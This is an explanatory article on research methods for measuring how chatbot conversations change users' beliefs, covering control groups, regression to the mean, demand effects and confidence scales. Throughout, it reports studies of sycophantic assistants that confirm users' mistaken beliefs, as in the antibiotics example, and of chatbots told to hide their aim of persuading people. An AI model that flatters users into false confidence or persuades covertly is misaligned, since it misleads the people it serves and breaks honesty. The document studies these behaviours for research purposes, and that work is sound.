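# Measuring how a conversation with an AI shifts what the user believes

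## What counts as a change of belief

People consult AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about their health, money and quarrels, and may come away believing something new or holding an old belief more or less firmly. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists try to measure these changes, most often by asking people what they think before and after a conversation. They want to know whether an assistant talks people out of mistaken beliefs or makes them more confident in those beliefs, and the text of a conversation is often not enough to tell.

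A man with a heavy cold thinks antibiotics will shorten it, and would put the chance that he is right at 65%. He is wrong, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. He asks an assistant which antibiotic works fastest. It names the drugs that doctors often prescribe for sinus and chest infections, and suggests seeing a doctor about the dose. He thanks it and leaves 95% sure that antibiotics will shorten his cold. Each statement about the drugs may be accurate. He never mentions how sure he is, so someone reading the chat could not tell that he had become more confident in a false belief.

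The case is invented, but people do ask this sort of question. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations with chatbots, found leading questions in about 23% of the messages that sought a treatment. In these, the user asks whether a particular drug will work instead of asking what works best. Many of these questions do no harm, since the drug may be the right one. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, write in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) that they cannot tell from transcripts whether the assistant changed anyone's mind.

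Users' own accounts of a conversation are not reliable either. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix faulty machine-learning programs with help from two chatbots. The researchers had instructed one chatbot to go along with the students' misconceptions, and 17 of the 24 students did not notice that it was more agreeable than the other.

### Belief, confidence and attitude

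A belief is what a person takes to be true. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they show the person a sentence, such as "antibiotics shorten a cold", and ask how much they agree with it or how confident they are in it. Confidence here means how probable the person thinks the sentence is, from 0 to 100%. A rating of 50% means the person has no view either way, and a rating of 5% means they believe rather firmly that the sentence is false.

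An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, and it need not be true or false. A single conversation can change a person's attitude without changing their beliefs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, asked 149 students to discuss climate change with ChatGPT. On a seven-point scale, the students' misconceptions stayed at 2.20, while their support for climate action rose from 5.58 to 5.81. If the researchers had measured only support, they might have concluded that the students had learned something.

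The belief shift is the rating after the conversation minus the rating before it. A belief switch is a change of side, for example from "probably true" to "probably false", which on a 0–100 scale means crossing 50. Both terms come from *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), where a shift is positive if it moves towards the AI's position. The man with the cold shifted by +30 without switching, while somebody who goes from 52 to 48 switches with a shift of only 4 points.

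A study's findings can depend on whether it takes confidence into account or only counts correct beliefs. Bo and colleagues gave 24 students a quiz of true and false statements before and after each chat. Students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot than with the other on a score that weighted each answer by their confidence, but the number of correct beliefs did not differ detectably. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a small difference in that number.

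People can also report both an attitude and how sure they are of it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. Opinions moved in about 37% of discussions, whichever version people talked to. But people lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the version told to put accuracy first, against 3.6% with the unmodified model. The overall test for differences among the four versions in how often people lost confidence fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests.

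### From a change to an effect

In the same study by Lu and colleagues, misconceptions about flu vaccination fell from 2.93 to 2.43. It is tempting to credit ChatGPT. But every student talked to ChatGPT, so nobody knows what half an hour of thinking about vaccines, or simply meeting the same questions twice, would have done. A change becomes evidence of an effect only against a control group, people who answer the same questions at the same points without the conversation under study:

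**effect = mean shift with the assistant − mean shift in the control group**

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) applied this to conspiracy theories. Participants named a theory they believed and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then talked with an AI that argued against the theory, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Average belief fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, in the first group and by 1.4 points in the control group. The effect is therefore −14.6 − (−1.4), or −13.2 points.

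Subtracting the change that occurs without the chatbot can also make the estimated effect larger. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot on conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theories fell by 7.06 points with the chatbot and rose by 0.82 points without it, so the effect was −7.88 points, slightly larger than the raw change.

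A control group can drift because of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme when repeated. Costello and colleagues analysed only people who began at 50 or above, and a few of them presumably qualified because their first rating was high by chance. The same subtraction works for switches. Among participants who started above the midpoint, 23.1% ended below it after talking to the arguing AI and 1.5% did after the control chat, so the arguing AI accounts for roughly 22 switches per 100 believers.

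An effect is relative to what the control group did. Bo and colleagues compared two chatbots, so their result shows the effect of agreeableness but not whether students would have been better off with no chatbot. The measured effect is also an average. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but nobody can observe what the man with the cold would have believed that evening if he hadn't opened the chat.

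### Four outcomes, and an average of zero

If we also consider whether the beliefs are true, a conversation can have four outcomes of interest: the user gains a true belief, gains a false one, has an error corrected, or has an error entrenched. An error is entrenched when the conversation makes the user more confident in it or makes it harder to correct. The table gives invented ratings from four people for the false sentence "antibiotics shorten a cold". Colin is the man from the opening case.

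| Person | Before | After | Shift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50 | 25 | −25 | True belief gained (antibiotics do not help) |
| Owen | 50 | 75 | +25 | False belief gained |
| Marta | 65 | 35 | −30 | Error corrected |
| Colin | 65 | 95 | +30 | Error entrenched |
| Mean | 57.5 | 57.5 | 0 | |

The mean shift is zero, although all four people moved by at least 25 points. Mean error doesn't show this movement either. The sentence is false, so the right rating is 0 and each person's error equals their rating. The mean error is therefore 57.5 both before and after. Counting switches identifies only Marta, because Ruth and Owen had no side to change from and Colin stayed on his. Averaging the sizes of the shifts without their signs gives 27.5, but this treats Marta's correction and Colin's entrenchment as the same and counts random slider movements as influence.

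To separate the four, a study can sort people by their initial beliefs and then check whether each group moved toward or away from the truth. Bo and colleagues divided the students' initial beliefs into wrong, neutral and correct. The less agreeable chatbot significantly improved the wrong beliefs, while the agreeable one did not. Neither had a significant effect on beliefs that were already correct. The researchers describe this as sycophancy reinforcing misconceptions. Read strictly, the result shows a missed correction and not yet entrenchment in the sense used here, because the students' errors only failed to shrink.

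Researchers can measure a shift in belief by subtracting a rating taken before the conversation from one taken after it. To identify an error, they need to know the correct answer. Quizzes and medical facts provide one, but quarrels between friends do not, so researchers sometimes use other people's judgement instead. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 804 people read about an interpersonal dilemma and then saw an AI reply that either endorsed the user's conduct or sided with the human consensus. People who saw the endorsing replies were more convinced that they were in the right. Whether that counts as an entrenched error depends on how far one trusts the consensus. There is no standard of any kind for judging views on the four-day week, so a researcher can report that they changed but not whether they became more mistaken.

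### Sycophancy

Much of the worry about entrenchment concerns sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It comes at least partly from training, because developers tune models on human ratings and people often rate agreement highly. Using an automatic classifier, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude, and in 25% of those about relationships. Sycophancy includes several behaviours that don't always occur together. Naveed and Fain created a mildly and a strongly sycophantic version of one model, and on a standard test both validated users in about 94% of replies. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the mild version ended up correct on 44.7% of questions and the strong version on 8.7%.

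An assistant that agrees with a user can raise the user's confidence without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a user who holds a hypothesis *h\** and mentions it to an assistant. An unbiased source would draw its examples from the world as it is, but a sycophantic assistant draws them from *p(d | h\*)*, the data one would expect if the user were right. A user who treats these examples as independent evidence and updates correctly by Bayes' rule will grow steadily more certain of *h\** while learning nothing about the world. Batista and Griffiths also prove that, averaged over users and the examples they receive, the probability of each hypothesis is exactly the same after such an exchange as before, which matches the zero at the bottom of the table.

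In one experiment, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was "all even". If someone guessed "goes up by two", a chatbot instructed to confirm guesses would answer with 8-10-12, an honest example that doesn't expose the mistake. Of the people who used an unmodified chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. The unmodified chatbot inflated confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic.

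### Why persuasion and entrenchment need different tests

In a persuasion study, the assistant argues for a position and the researcher measures whether users move towards it. Costello and colleagues could do this because their AI always argued that the conspiracy theory was false. A sycophantic assistant has no position of its own for users to move towards. Suppose half its users start at 70 out of 100 and leave at 85, while the other half start at 30 and leave at 15. The mean shift is zero, so a test for persuasion would detect no effect, even though every user moved 15 points further in the direction they already leaned.

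To detect hardening, researchers have to measure how far each person moved in the direction they first leaned or, roughly equivalently, check whether the gap between the two camps widened (here from 40 points to 70). Hardening counts as entrenchment only if the belief is also wrong, and one of the two camps is right. Regression to the mean can also mask hardening, because it pulls extreme ratings back towards the middle.

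Sycophantic replies do not always widen the gap between people with opposite leanings. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, from forecasting the stock market to sharing money with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI. The AI was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. The chats nevertheless narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would widen. The likeliest explanation is that the replies carried enough useful information to outweigh the flattery, since a version prompted to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less. The study measured choices rather than beliefs, so the result does not apply directly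 to Colin and his antibiotics, but it does show that a sycophantic transcript is not proof that the user has become more convinced.

### The methods and three standards for judging them

Researchers measure a change of belief in five main ways. In a before-and-after probe, they ask the user the same question about a belief before and after the conversation. In confidence elicitation, they ask for a probability, sometimes with a payment designed to reward honest answers. In a think-aloud protocol, they record people saying what they are thinking as they work. A behavioural proxy is an action, such as signing a petition, donating or changing an answer, that the researcher takes as evidence of belief. A transcript judge is a language model prompted to rate or predict something about a conversation from its text.

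Any of these measures must first be valid, meaning that it tracks the belief itself rather than something easier to record. Ratings based on transcripts need the most validation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applied automated ratings to 1.5 million Claude conversations and reported mainly the *potential* for distorted beliefs, because what users go on to value and do often lies outside the chat.

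The second is reactivity, which means that measuring a belief may change it. If someone had asked Colin to rate his belief before he opened the chat, he might have started to doubt it or felt bound to defend it. Costello and colleagues checked for one form of this by having some participants rate their theory before they set out the evidence for it, rather than after, as in the usual procedure. Belief fell by 10.3 points in this group and by 10.9 with the usual order, so the order seems to have mattered little. The check cannot show how rating itself affects belief, because everyone in the study gave a rating before the chat.

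The third standard is cost per conversation, which limits how many conversations researchers can study. Batista and Griffiths paid $1.10 for a session with a median length of 5.4 minutes. Bo and colleagues, who combined quizzes with thinking aloud and an interview, paid about $18 for up to 90 minutes and two chatbot sessions, or about $9 per conversation, excluding the researchers' time. With no participants to pay, Anthropic's researchers could use a classifier to pick out about 38,000 requests for guidance from a sample of a million chats.

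## Asking users before and after the conversation

The most direct way to measure a belief shift is to ask people the same question before and after they chat with the AI. The researcher has to make several design decisions, and a poor one can inflate or shrink the measured shift. The conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues is a useful guide because they varied several of these decisions. They ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults in total, the first with 1,290 in eight groups and the second with 903 in three.

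### Choosing the statement and the scale

The researcher first needs a statement to ask about, and can write it in advance. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, used eight true and eight false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. With fixed statements, everyone answers the same questions and the researcher knows the right answers. But many participants will have no view on a given statement, or will already be right about it. To avoid this, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, first asked people about six popular ideas that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and then had ChatGPT discuss one that the person held. In their initial pool, 93% held at least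 one.

Conspiracy theories come in too many versions for a short list, so Costello and colleagues asked participants to describe a theory they found credible and explain what had led them to it. A language model condensed the two answers into a one-sentence assertion, which the participant rated. Participants also said whether the summary was accurate, and in the second experiment the researchers excluded the 88 people who said it was not. This method gives each person a sentence they care about, but it requires more recruits, because some people have no theory to describe. In the first experiment, 1,828 of the 3,988 people who entered named no conspiracy theory. The method also makes the accuracy of participants' beliefs harder to score, because everyone rates a different sentence and some conspiracies are real.

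A generated sentence can also include the participant's own evidence. Suppose someone rates the sentence "NASA faked the moon landing, because the flag waves in the film". If the AI explains that a rod held the flag out and the rating falls, the person may have given up only the point about the flag. For one group, the researchers therefore told the summarising model to leave out the participant's evidence. Belief fell by 13.3 points in this group and by 10.9 with the standard summary, so such concessions do not explain the fall.

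They used a rating slider from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). This scale can record a move from 80 to 66, which a true-or-false question would miss, but people do not place a slider in exactly the same spot twice. Researchers can reduce this random error by asking several questions and averaging the answers. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) did this with three questions about each policy they studied.

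Agreement scales have another weakness, because some people tend to agree with any statement. DiGiuseppe and Robison therefore had participants choose between the mistaken statement and the economists' view before asking how strongly they agreed with their choice. Unlike a scoring rule, none of these formats gives people a financial reason to report their true probability.

### Placing the first rating

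A researcher could leave out the first rating altogether and compare the groups only after the chat. Random assignment would make the comparison fair. But people differ widely in what they believe to begin with, and in a small sample these differences can swamp the effect of a conversation. If *r* is the correlation between the first and second ratings, adjusting for the first removes a share *r*² of the variance in the second. The number of participants needed falls in proportion:

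**sample needed with a first rating ≈ (1 − *r*²) × sample needed without one**

If ratings before and after the conversation have a correlation of 0.8, a study that would have needed 1,000 people needs about 360. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites similar figures: to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need around 1,000 people without a first measurement and 200 to 600 with one. The first rating also shows who was mistaken at the start, and without it researchers can't tell a corrected error from a belief that was right all along.

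The main objection is that the first question may change the answer to the second. It may draw attention to things the person would not have considered, or give away the purpose of the study. People may also repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six survey experiments and found no significant difference in the estimated effects. In a later, larger test with 13,163 Americans, Jordan and colleagues found slightly but consistently smaller effects when people had answered the question beforehand. They still recommend measuring beliefs beforehand for most purposes, since the gain in precision usually outweighs the small bias. Their treatments were short texts and wording changes on subjects such as foreign aid and welfare, so the bias could be larger or smaller for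 a ten-minute conversation.

A longer questionnaire may also make more people drop out. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* notes that the promised gain in precision assumes the sample stays the same size. If answers before and after the conversation have a correlation of 0.8, a study could lose more than half its participants and still gain precision. The greater danger is that the people who drop out differ from those who stay.

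The timing of the first rating could also matter. Costello and colleagues normally asked for it after participants had written out their evidence, which might have exposed gaps in their reasoning or helped them rehearse their case. When the researchers asked for the rating before this step instead, belief fell by about the same amount. The first ratings were also close, at 82.5 before writing and 80.5 after it.

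### Random assignment and the control conversation

Assigning people to groups after the first rating is safest, because the assignment then cannot influence that rating, and any rule that excludes people based on it affects all groups alike. Costello and colleagues did this in their second experiment. The control group also talked to an AI and answered the belief question twice, so it differed from the treatment group mainly in the topic of conversation. The researchers picked one of three unrelated topics at random for each person in the control group, so that the result would not depend on the peculiarities of a single topic, such as firefighters.

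Belief fell by 13.2 points more after the conspiracy dialogue than after the unrelated chat about cats and dogs, but it also fell by 1.4 points after the unrelated chat. That smaller fall is most likely regression to the mean, because the study admitted only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher. Someone's rating might drift between 40 and 60 from one hour to the next. If they first give a rating of 58, they enter the study, and their next rating will probably be lower. If they first give a rating of 42, they are excluded, so the average doesn't include the rise that would probably have followed.

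For a group selected in this way, a simple approximation gives the expected second rating:

**expected second rating = *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*)**

Here *x* is the group's average first rating, *m* is the average among everyone before the selection, and *r* is again the correlation between the two ratings. The control group's first average was 80.6. If *m* was 70 and *r* was 0.87, the expected second average is 70 + 0.87 × 10.6, or 79.2, which matches the group's actual second average. A modest amount of inconsistency could therefore account for the whole decline. But the values of *m* and *r* are invented, and the decline is small enough to be chance. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 4.2 points to a rise of 1.2.

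Both groups met the same entry rule, so regression to the mean cannot explain much of the larger fall. The first experiment had no group with an unrelated chat. Belief fell by 10.9 points after its standard dialogue, but a point or so of that was probably drift rather than an effect of the dialogue.

Some researchers save on participants by giving everyone both conversations in random order, as Bo and colleagues did with their agreeable and less agreeable chatbots. The risk is carryover, meaning that the first conversation affects the answers given after the second. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out the resulting bias. Let τ be the true average effect of the treatment. Let δ be the average carryover among people who had the control first, minus the average carryover among people who had the treatment first. Comparing the groups after the first round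 gives τ, and comparing them after the second gives τ + δ. Averaging the two rounds gives:

**estimated effect = τ + δ/2**

If the true effect is −10 points and δ is +4, the study will report −8. Carryover that is equal in both orders doesn't bias the result, because δ is then zero. Researchers often test for unequal carryover and average the rounds if they find none, but this test has little statistical power. When Liu and Zhang added an artificial difference in carryover to real data, the test did not detect it. They advise researchers to use knowledge of the subject to justify assuming equal carryover, and to report how large a difference would overturn the result.

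That argument would be hard to make for Colin's belief about antibiotics. If the first chatbot tells him that antibiotics do not act on viruses, he will still know it when he starts talking to the second. It is better to give him a new topic for the second chat or to test the second chatbot on someone else.

### What the conversation contributes

In the standard dialogue, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI. Costello and colleagues gave the AI the theory, the participant's rating and the participant's reasons, and told it to persuade the participant that the theory was wrong. They then changed the instructions to find out which parts of the conversation mattered. When they told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard dialogue. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief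 fell by only 3.8 points. Among people who started above the midpoint, 5.7% ended below it in this "no facts" group, compared with 16.5% in the standard dialogue.

The "no facts" group also helps to validate the measurement. These participants wrote out their evidence, answered the same question twice and talked to an AI that said their theory was false. The AI then used stories and emotional appeals, often asking them to think of the people caught up in the events, such as the victims of 9/11. If the fall in belief came mainly from the questionnaire, or from a wish to please an AI that disagreed, it should have been about as large in this group, but most of it disappeared without evidence from the AI.

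The back-and-forth mattered less. In the second experiment, reading one tailored message without being able to reply had 79% of the full dialogue's effect (margin of error 58% to 101%). For a researcher who wants to test many arguments cheaply, a single message may be a reasonable substitute, though it leaves out how users steer a conversation.

### People who leave, and differences too small to see

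Random assignment makes groups comparable only if people stay in them. In the second experiment, 5.1% of those who began the conspiracy dialogue gave no second rating, compared with 2.4% in the control group and 0.8% of those who read the single message. Some left because a technical fault kept the AI's first message from appearing, but the imbalance remained when the researchers excluded those cases. If people quit because they disliked being contradicted, the dialogue would look more persuasive than it was.

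Costello and colleagues accounted for dropout by assuming that the 26 people who left had not changed their minds. When they set each person's second rating equal to the first and repeated the analysis, the effect shrank only from 13.2 to 12.5 points. This assumption is cautious but not the worst case, because a person who leaves in anger may be more convinced than before. If all 18 people who quit the conspiracy dialogue had moved 20 points towards their theory, the average fall in that group would still have been about 12.8 points instead of 14.6. Dropout was too rare here to matter much, but in a study that lost a quarter of one group, the same exercise could eliminate the effect.

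The comparisons that found no difference call for more caution. The first experiment had an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a difference between a variant and the standard dialogue only if the true difference was at least about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the 10.9-point fall. The results are therefore good evidence that no variant except "no facts" removed most of the effect, but they don't rule out that another variant removed a quarter of it.

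### Demand effects in both directions

After an AI has argued against someone's theory for three rounds, the person can easily guess why they are being asked the same question again. Giving the answer they think the researcher wants is called a demand effect. The usual worry is that participants lower their ratings to oblige the researcher without changing their minds, so the study overstates the shift. But people can also resent being pushed and keep their rating the same even though the arguments have weakened their belief, in which case the study understates the shift.

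Evidence from ordinary survey experiments is fairly reassuring about demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five earlier designs with over 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers were looking for. This did not change the effects, and even paying people to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently change them. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects, and that researchers can put bounds on their size where doubts remain.

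*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) bounds the effect of demand by creating it deliberately and measuring what it does. In a chat study, the researcher might tell one group that ratings are expected to fall and another that they are expected to rise. If the groups end with ratings of 64 and 68, the rating without any demand should lie between them. This works only if the hints affect ratings at least as much as participants' own guesses about what the researcher expects.

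Costello and colleagues told participants that the purpose was to see how people and AI can discuss complicated topics. They also told one group that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was untrue. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group and by 10.9 points in the standard group, a difference well within the range of chance.

Two other experiments from 2026 found that a warning did make a difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. A prominent label saying that it was an AI had no effect, probably because nearly everyone already knew. But when people also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to conceal its aim, their attitudes shifted half as much. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party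 they opposed. The strongest version of the warning, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, cut the shift by 28%.

| Study | What people learned before the chat | Mean shift without it | Mean shift with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | The AI will try to change their mind | −10.9 (0–100 scale) | −9.1 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The AI's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim | +12.6 (0–100 scale) | +6.3 |
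| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against their party | −1.20 (0–4 scale) | −0.86 |

In all three studies, the people who received no warning still had the persuasive conversation, so the table shows how a warning changes persuasion. The shifts are raw changes and may include some drift.

The results conflict less than they seem to. In the conspiracy study, the 95% interval for the announcement's effect runs from 6.1 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more. That range includes both a 28% cut (about 3 points) and a halving (about 5.4 points). The announcement may have had an effect like those in the other two studies, and the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

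The warnings also differed in what they implied about the AI. People in the conspiracy study learned that the AI would argue with them, but they also read on the same page that it was "neutral and non-judgmental". In the other two experiments, people learned that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim of persuading them, or that it was biased against their side. Openly trying to persuade people may not make an AI much less persuasive as long as they think it is honest. The subject matter could also play a part, because people can resist persuasion more easily on a policy attitude than on a question of fact. That cannot be the whole explanation, since DiGiuseppe and Robison studied beliefs about how the economy works and still found a smaller shift.

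A smaller shift after a warning could mean that people resisted the arguments, or only that they refused to show they had been moved. The transcripts support real resistance. DiGiuseppe and Robison used a language model to compare conversations in pairs, and people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, participants who had seen the instructions also reported more counterarguing and stayed in the conversation longer. Announcing the aim is therefore a poor test for demand effects on its own, because it changes the conversation as well as people's answers afterwards. But the results do count against the simplest worry, that the shift comes mostly from people obliging the researcher. If it did, telling them what the AI was trying to do should have made the shift larger, and it didn't in any of the three studies.

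### Asking again weeks later

Researchers can also guard against demand effects by asking again later, because someone who lowers a rating out of politeness has little reason to keep it low two months on. Costello, Pennycook and Rand first used their procedure in two experiments, published in 2024, that tested whether facts could change the minds of people who believed conspiracy theories. In a newer study, Costello and colleagues report effects of 17.0 and 12.8 points in those experiments, relative to unrelated chats, and say the effect persisted without substantive change at a two-month follow-up. In the newer study itself, they took the second rating right after the conversation, so its evidence on what makes the AI persuasive covers only immediate change.

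A follow-up needs the control group too, because beliefs also change with the news and with further thought. Some participants will also drop out. About 12 days after the first of the 2024 experiments, 78.0% of one group and 78.7% of the other completed a further survey. The almost equal losses help when comparing the groups, but more than a fifth of the participants were missing. Some who return may also remember their earlier answer and repeat it.

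In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) criticize most research on AI persuasion for treating it as a short-term change of attitude that people report in a survey. They also want to know whether people revise their beliefs for good, act differently or look for information in new places. In the public transcripts of the 2024 study, they found participants who were furious with the chatbot. One wrote "I can't argue with a computer", and another told it to take a hike. Wardle and colleagues warn that the conversations may have reinforced these participants' beliefs.

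Before-and-after ratings can answer part of this criticism. The angry participants also gave a second rating, so comparing each person's two ratings would show whether they had become surer of their theory, even though the average doesn't show this. The ratings can't answer the rest of the criticism, because a rating taken minutes after a chat can't show what someone will read next month, and a change in attitude often doesn't predict what a person will do.

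### Assistants that nobody has told to persuade

The assistant Colin consulted had no instructions to change his mind. Researchers can study such conversations with the same before-and-after questions, but they need something to compare the shift with. Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared a chatbot with the internet search that people might otherwise have used. They asked 1,147 people in Britain to rate the 16 political statements on a seven-point scale. Each person then used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again.

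The two topics that a person did not research served as controls. If someone became more agreeable during the session, or grew careless towards the end, this should have affected all four topics. Comparing topics within the same person removes such influences, along with stable differences between people. The design assumes that researching one topic doesn't change views on the others. If reading about immigration also shifts someone's views on criminal justice, a control topic, the estimated effect is too small.

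Research improved people's beliefs. Agreement with true statements rose relative to agreement with false ones, and it rose by 0.26 more on the researched topics than on the others, on the scale of the statistical model. The chatbots' estimated advantage over search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Before the analysis, the researchers had decided to treat anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and they take the result as support for the claim in their title. But by the usual rule, two treatments count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the negligible range, and this one doesn't. The study therefore found no difference between chatbots and search, but it did not show that they are equally good. The chatbots could have been better than search by as much as half the average benefit of doing research, or worse by as much as a third of it.

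In another experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a side chosen at random. Neither version changed beliefs detectably more than GPT-4o without those instructions. This is mildly reassuring about sycophancy, but the analysis averages over users who began on different sides. If users on both sides became more convinced of their views, the changes could have cancelled out.

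The comparison with search is already dated. The chatbots in the study could not look things up online, as most now can, and many search engines now put an AI summary above their results, so a group told to use search today may be reading AI text too. Dropout was similar in the two groups, at 5.9% with chatbots and 7.3% with search. Each session included nearly 20 minutes of research, so the method takes a lot of participants' time to produce data on a handful of statements.

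Many political questions have no right answer against which to score a shift in belief. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) instead compares the shift with those seen in deliberative polls, which avoids having to decide which policy is better. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then states its views again. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction, Hewitt and colleagues count that as a reason to think its influence is benign.

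The researchers took 65 proposals from four earlier polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and the behaviour of chatbots, and recruited 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six AI models. Three-quarters of the participants discussed an assigned proposal, and the rest talked to the same models about travel. An even split would have allowed a more precise comparison between the policy and travel groups, but the researchers also wanted to compare the models with one another, which required many policy conversations. The travel group was particularly important because half the topics concerned AI chatbots, and using a chatbot might itself change what people think about them.

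Across the proposals, average views tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for the general political questions and for those about chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues found no such association in the travel group, but that group was only a third as large, so a weak association would have been harder to detect. The six models hardly differed in their influence, even though participants liked some much better than others.

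In the original polls, people's views moved closer together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. After the AI conversations, the gap between the parties did not narrow, and views were slightly more spread out than before, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be the reason, since a chatbot may contradict people less than their fellow citizens do, but they did not test this. The increase in spread was statistically significant when they compared ratings before and after the policy conversations, but not when they compared it with the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). It is therefore not yet good evidence that the policy conversations made people's views diverge.

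## Getting people to report their confidence truthfully

When Colin moves a slider from 65 to 95, the researcher needs to know what the two numbers mean to him and whether they reflect what he really thinks. Wording the question carefully helps make the meaning clear. Economists try to encourage honesty by paying people according to how accurate their reports are, though this sometimes backfires.

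### Agreement and probability

Researchers can ask Colin how strongly he agrees that antibiotics shorten a cold, or how probable he thinks it is. If he ticks "somewhat agree", he may think the claim is probably true, or he may be certain that antibiotics shorten some colds and not others. Unlike that answer, a probability can be checked against the facts, at least over many statements. If he gives each of a hundred statements a 70% chance, about 70 should be true. Many sliders can be read either way. In the conspiracy study, a rating of 80 on a slider from "definitely false" to "definitely true" looks like an 80% chance, but a participant might have meant only "fairly sure".

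Some researchers make probabilities more concrete by asking about frequencies. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants estimated a predictor's accuracy by imagining they played a game 100 times. This suits events that can repeat, but if Colin imagines 100 colds, he will report how many of them antibiotics would shorten, not how sure he is of the general claim. The economist Paul Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends asking for the probability of a single event, because a belief about a frequency is a distribution over possible values.

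A slider also doesn't let people decline to answer. In one comparison in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice suspended judgement 36% of the time, and people who could consult an AI suspended it much less often. On a slider, a person who has never thought about the question and a person who finds the evidence evenly balanced will both choose 50, but a separate "don't know" option distinguishes them.

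### Rounding, noise and ceilings

People often round their confidence when they report it. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type, and they often answered in multiples of 5 or 10. If someone rounds to the nearest ten, their answers show no change when their confidence rises from 66 to 74, but a ten-point change when it rises from 74 to 76. Over many people, these errors mostly cancel out.

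Ratings can also cluster at 50, because people use it to mean "no idea". This doesn't always happen. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. The range from 46% to 50% was the least used, with 2.5% of answers. This may be because their slider had no preset position that people could leave untouched, and because most people have some impression of a stranger's age. An unfamiliar question might produce more 50s. Wu and colleagues removed the midpoint so that everyone had to take a side, but someone with no view can then switch sides by chance.

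Because a shift combines two ratings, it contains the random error of both. If the error in each rating has a standard deviation of *s*, and the two errors are independent:

**standard deviation of the shift from noise alone = √2 × *s***

If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation *s* of 7 points, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so a ten-point shift in one person is weak evidence that their belief changed. Averaged over 400 people, the standard deviation falls to half a point. When Wu and colleagues asked for the second rating, they marked each person's first rating on the slider. This prevents people from misremembering their first rating, but it may also encourage them to stick to it.

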